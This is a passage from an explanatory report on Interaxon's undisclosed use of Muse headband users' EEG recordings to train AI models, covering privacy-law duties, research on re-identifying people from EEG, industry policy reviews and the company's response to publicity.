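Interaxon accepts the main criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* quotes the company's response to the reporters: "We agree users should be explicitly informed." Interaxon then changed its privacy policy to say that it uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models. According to Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, the company removed names and email addresses from the recordings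 before training.

The company did publicise the model. When it launched its Athena headband in 2025, its press release advertised a model "trained on over 80,000 sessions", as the National Education Policy Center notes. The company also told potential partners in the release that they could adapt the model to areas such as cognitive decline and mental health "without costly new datasets", according to Muse. But someone who bought an older headband may never see the release, and it doesn't tell her that her own sessions are among the 80,000.

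### What each instrument asked of Interaxon

No authority appears to have announced a finding against Interaxon, so the table lists duties rather than breaches. The four rows on privacy statutes assume that a recording without a name is still personal data, which Interaxon could dispute.

| Instrument | Duty | Enforcer | Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's federal privacy act | Tell customers about a new purpose and get their consent before using data for it | The Privacy Commissioner, then the Federal Court | Recommendations from the Commissioner; orders and damages from the court | The Commissioner can't impose a fine |
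| GDPR | Tell customers in the EU about a new purpose first, and have a legal basis for it | National data protection authorities, and customers in court | Fines, deletion orders and compensation | Fines are hard to collect from a company with no European assets |
| Colorado's privacy act | Get consent to process sensitive data, and to use data for an incompatible purpose | The attorney general and district attorneys | Up to $20,000 per violation, and court orders | Its definition may exclude recordings that nobody uses for identification |
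| California's privacy act | Disclose purposes at collection and give notice of incompatible new ones | The attorney general and the state privacy agency | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | It requires notice, but generally not consent |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Get an explicit opt-in or have another legal basis | Nobody | None | UNESCO's members adopted it after Interaxon had begun advertising the model |
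| ACM's code | Get consent before using personal information for a new purpose | ACM's ethics committee | Loss of membership | It covers individual engineers, not their employer |
| Interaxon's own policy | Keep the promises it makes | The FTC, for American customers | An order, which may require deleting a model | The old policy didn't mention AI training |

Interaxon is based in Toronto, so the main Canadian statute for this case is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000. Its general rules fit the case closely, though it doesn't mention brain data. Under the act, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect the customer to understand what she is agreeing to. A company can use personal information for research without consent only if the research needs the information, asking people is impracticable and the company tells the Privacy Commissioner beforehand.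 Interaxon held its customers' email addresses, so it would struggle to argue that asking them was impracticable.

The Commissioner can start an investigation without a complaint, and can publish the result or negotiate an agreement with the company. A bill that would have allowed penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Canada's Competition Bureau, which enforces the law on misleading marketing, has more power over broken privacy promises. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay it C$9 million over claims about how much control users had over their information.

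The GDPR applies to a Canadian company that offers its products to people in the EU. Under it, a company can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests rather than consent, though probably not for recordings that count as health data. Even then, it must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. A European regulator might therefore find it easier to challenge Interaxon's failure to tell users about the training than the training itself.

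The American rows depend on dates and company size. Colorado's amendment on neural data took effect in August 2024 and California's in January 2025, and Interaxon may have done some of its training before those dates. The general duties in both acts are older and already covered any personal information. Both acts bind Interaxon only if it has enough customers in the state or, in California, enough revenue.

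The ACM code is stricter than California's statute on this point because it prohibits engineers from reusing personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. But Muse's customers cannot tell which engineers to complain about.

A company's own policy can be the easiest instrument to enforce when it contains a clear promise. It is much less useful when it is silent, although the FTC can also treat a misleading omission as deception. Changing the wording later doesn't solve the problem retrospectively. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, for rewriting its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. Interaxon's new wording notifies people who record from now on, but it can't count as consent for recordings the company had already used.

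### Whether a recording without a name is personal data

In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as "legal rather than technical", because privacy law regulates data that identify a person. If Muse recordings without names no longer identify anyone, Interaxon could train on them without notice or consent under any of the four privacy statutes. Otherwise, the notice and consent duties may apply in full.

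The statutes define identifiable data differently. A Canadian court held in 2008 that information concerns an identifiable person if there is a serious possibility of identifying them from it, alone or combined with other available information. Colorado and California treat data as identifiable if anyone could reasonably link it to a person. They also require the company to commit publicly to keeping the data de-identified, so removing names isn't enough.

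In July 2026, the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, published a more detailed test in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* sets out the test's three criteria. A record should contain no unique combination of attributes that isolates one person, nobody should be able to link it to other data about her, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about her from it. An EEG recording would probably fail at least one of these criteria. A company can still argue from the context that the recording is anonymous, because a unique record is personal data only if someone has a realistic means of connecting it with a particular person.

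The same file can therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another. Suppose Interaxon keeps a customer's sessions in her account so that she can review them, and puts copies without her name into a training set. A simple program could match the copies to the originals because they contain the same signal. Unless Interaxon had deleted the originals or altered the copies, it could trace the copies to her, so they would probably still be personal data in its hands. A university that received only the copies might be unable to trace them to her.

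The European Commission has proposed making it clearer in the GDPR that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). The change would help the university more than Interaxon, because Interaxon could still match the data to people itself.

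### What the research on re-identification shows

Press coverage of the case cites Sadiq and Toorani (2026), *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, as evidence that removing names isn't enough. The paper says this, but it relies on earlier work and doesn't test whether anyone could be re-identified. Sadiq and Toorani tested differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one patient from the released data. They took EEG recordings from 17 patients, reduced each patient's recordings to 363 numbers and added noise at six strengths. Even with the least noise, the correlation between the protected numbers and the originals was only 0.07, so noise strong enough to protect these patients left little for a researcher to use.

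*Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 2026) provides better evidence on re-identification. The researchers used public EEG recordings of 54 people, each recorded in two laboratory sessions. They trained software on the first session, with each person labelled, and then had it identify who produced short stretches of the second. The best method was right 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The signal therefore carries a personal pattern that persists between sessions.

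Muhaimin and Nagarajan also hid most of that pattern by adjusting each person's recordings so that the relationships between electrodes were closer to the group average. Re-identification fell to 10%, while software that decoded which hand people were imagining moving lost only two percentage points of accuracy. A company could therefore do more than delete names, but this method has been tested against only five kinds of attack and might remove information that a sleep model needs.

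Those recordings came from laboratory caps, and Muhaimin and Nagarajan used 20 electrodes. *BrainPhone* (2026) used a setup closer to a consumer device, with only four electrodes over the left side of the forehead. Its software picked the right wearer out of 20 about 91% of the time from EEG recorded while the wearer spoke, and 83% while the wearer listened. It was tested on held-back stretches of the same recordings, and recognising someone on a different day may be harder. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cautions that findings from other equipment don't establish what anyone could learn from Muse recordings.

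In all these experiments, the software chose from a short list of people whose EEG it already had. Finding a stranger's name is much harder. For *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate 34 kinds of brain data from 1 to 5. EEG signals scored 3 for how well they distinguish one person from another, but only 2 for the likelihood that someone could attach an identity to them. Only unaltered structural scans, which show the face, counted as identifiable.

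The experts' main reason is that no widely available database links brain recordings to names. Many of them work on sharing brain data and benefit from loose rules, but this reason doesn't depend on their opinion. Matching a recording to a person also gets harder as the number of possible matches grows. Pernet and colleagues cite a model of how often someone could match a brain scan with the face removed to the right photograph. The estimate was 9.6% with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The rates may differ for EEG, but a success rate among 20 or 54 people is clearly a poor guide to the rate in an archive of hundreds of thousands.

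The experts' reasoning has a weak point when applied to Muse, because headband companies hold the kind of database that the public lacks. Their customers record EEG under named accounts. *BrainPhone* points out that an attacker needs only EEG collected under a known account. Someone who stole a company's archive could compare it with a supposedly anonymous training set and look for the same people.

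Trained models carry a related risk. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examines services that release only an EEG foundation model's numerical summary of a recording, and finds that the summary can still reveal personal attributes. An attacker can also use the summary to identify the person, but again only if he already has a reference recording of her.

The research partly supports both Interaxon's critics and its defenders. Removing names and email addresses makes it unlikely that a stranger could identify a Muse customer from her recording. But anyone who has another recording of her could still identify her, and Interaxon is the most likely to have one.

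### How typical the case is

Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the investigation, consumer neurotechnology companies have accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG, and several are using recordings to develop brain foundation models. The total is far more than the 50,000 hours in Interaxon's Muse case, but it doesn't show what share of companies train models without saying so.

The reporters also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Bradbury gives these results:

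| What the reporters found | Companies |
|---|---|
| Explicitly promise not to sell users' brain data | 6 |
| Allow brain data to pass to a new owner if someone buys the company | More than two-thirds |
| Have a privacy policy only for website visitors | 11 |
| Have no privacy policy | 4 |

Fifteen companies therefore had no policy on the data their devices collect, and 42 had one. If the reporters calculated "more than two-thirds" from all 57, at least 39 companies allow a transfer to a buyer, which is nearly all of those with a relevant policy. Recordings that a customer entrusts to one company may later belong to another.

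Bradbury and Tech Times UK don't explain how the reporters chose the 57 companies, so the results may not represent the whole industry. The 51 companies in the first row don't rule out a sale, but they haven't necessarily sold anything, and some may never have considered it.

The other large review is the Neurorights Foundation's 2024 audit, which found that 29 of 30 companies set no meaningful limits on their access to customers' brain data. The Foundation assessed the companies' privacy policies and user agreements under five headings, including data sharing, security and users' rights. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* takes the result to mean that most firms can use the data as they please, including by selling it.

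The two reviews measured different things, so their figures don't show an improvement between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 97% of the companies set no meaningful limits on their access, and in 2026, 89% didn't promise not to sell. A company that promises never to sell recordings, yet keeps them all and trains its own models on them, could be one of the six that made that promise in the 2026 review and still be one of the 29 without meaningful limits in the 2024 audit.

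The samples differ too. The Foundation looked only at consumer products available online, while the Science reporters looked at companies that collect brain data, which could include other kinds of business. Neither review shows whether companies are getting better or worse. Researchers could measure that by applying the same questions to the 2024 and 2026 policies of the companies on both lists.

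Both reviews also measure what companies write rather than what they do. In the Muse case, nobody could have discovered the AI training by reading Interaxon's old policy. Policies can also overstate what a company does, because lawyers often reserve rights that it never uses. Technical inspections come closer to measuring conduct. Scientific American cites work from 2018 in which the ethicist Marcello Ienca and his colleagues found that most consumer brain-computer interfaces didn't use secure channels for sharing data. Ienca believes this hasn't changed, but a new inspection would be stronger evidence.

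### What publicity changed

許 (2026), in *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI*, reports that EMOTIV had trained what it calls a Large Brain Model on recordings from users of its high-end devices. Under pressure from the same investigation, EMOTIV changed its policy so that it can train models on de-identified neural data only if the customer opts in. The reported change at Interaxon informs customers but does not give them this choice.

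EMOTIV lost *Girardi v. Emotiv* in 2023, but the loss appears to have changed little for its customers outside Chile. On the narrower matter of AI training, reporters seem to have obtained a change for all its customers that the lawsuit had not.

In April 2025, the three US senators who later introduced the MIND Act also asked the FTC to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle brain data, according to ZME Science. The agency doesn't appear to have brought a public case against any of these companies since, and Interaxon's policy didn't mention AI training until reporters asked about it.

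The timing makes it very likely that the reporters' questions caused both companies to act. But the privacy statutes may have added to the pressure, even though nobody had visibly enforced them, because a company that expects an article about its undisclosed use of customers' data also has reason to fear a regulator or a lawsuit. We can't tell from this case how much of the effect came from publicity and how much from the statutes.

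Publicity is also hard to repeat. Reporters took a year to examine 57 companies, and the accounts describe policy changes at only two. Interaxon had made the reporters' work easier by advertising its model. A company that trained one for its own use without announcing it would be much harder to find, and after this episode some companies may say less in their press releases.

The changes came too late for the recordings the companies had already used. Reportedly, neither company has agreed to delete or retrain its model. A Muse customer who dislikes the new policy can stop wearing the headband, but if her sessions are among the 50,000 hours, the model has already been trained on them.
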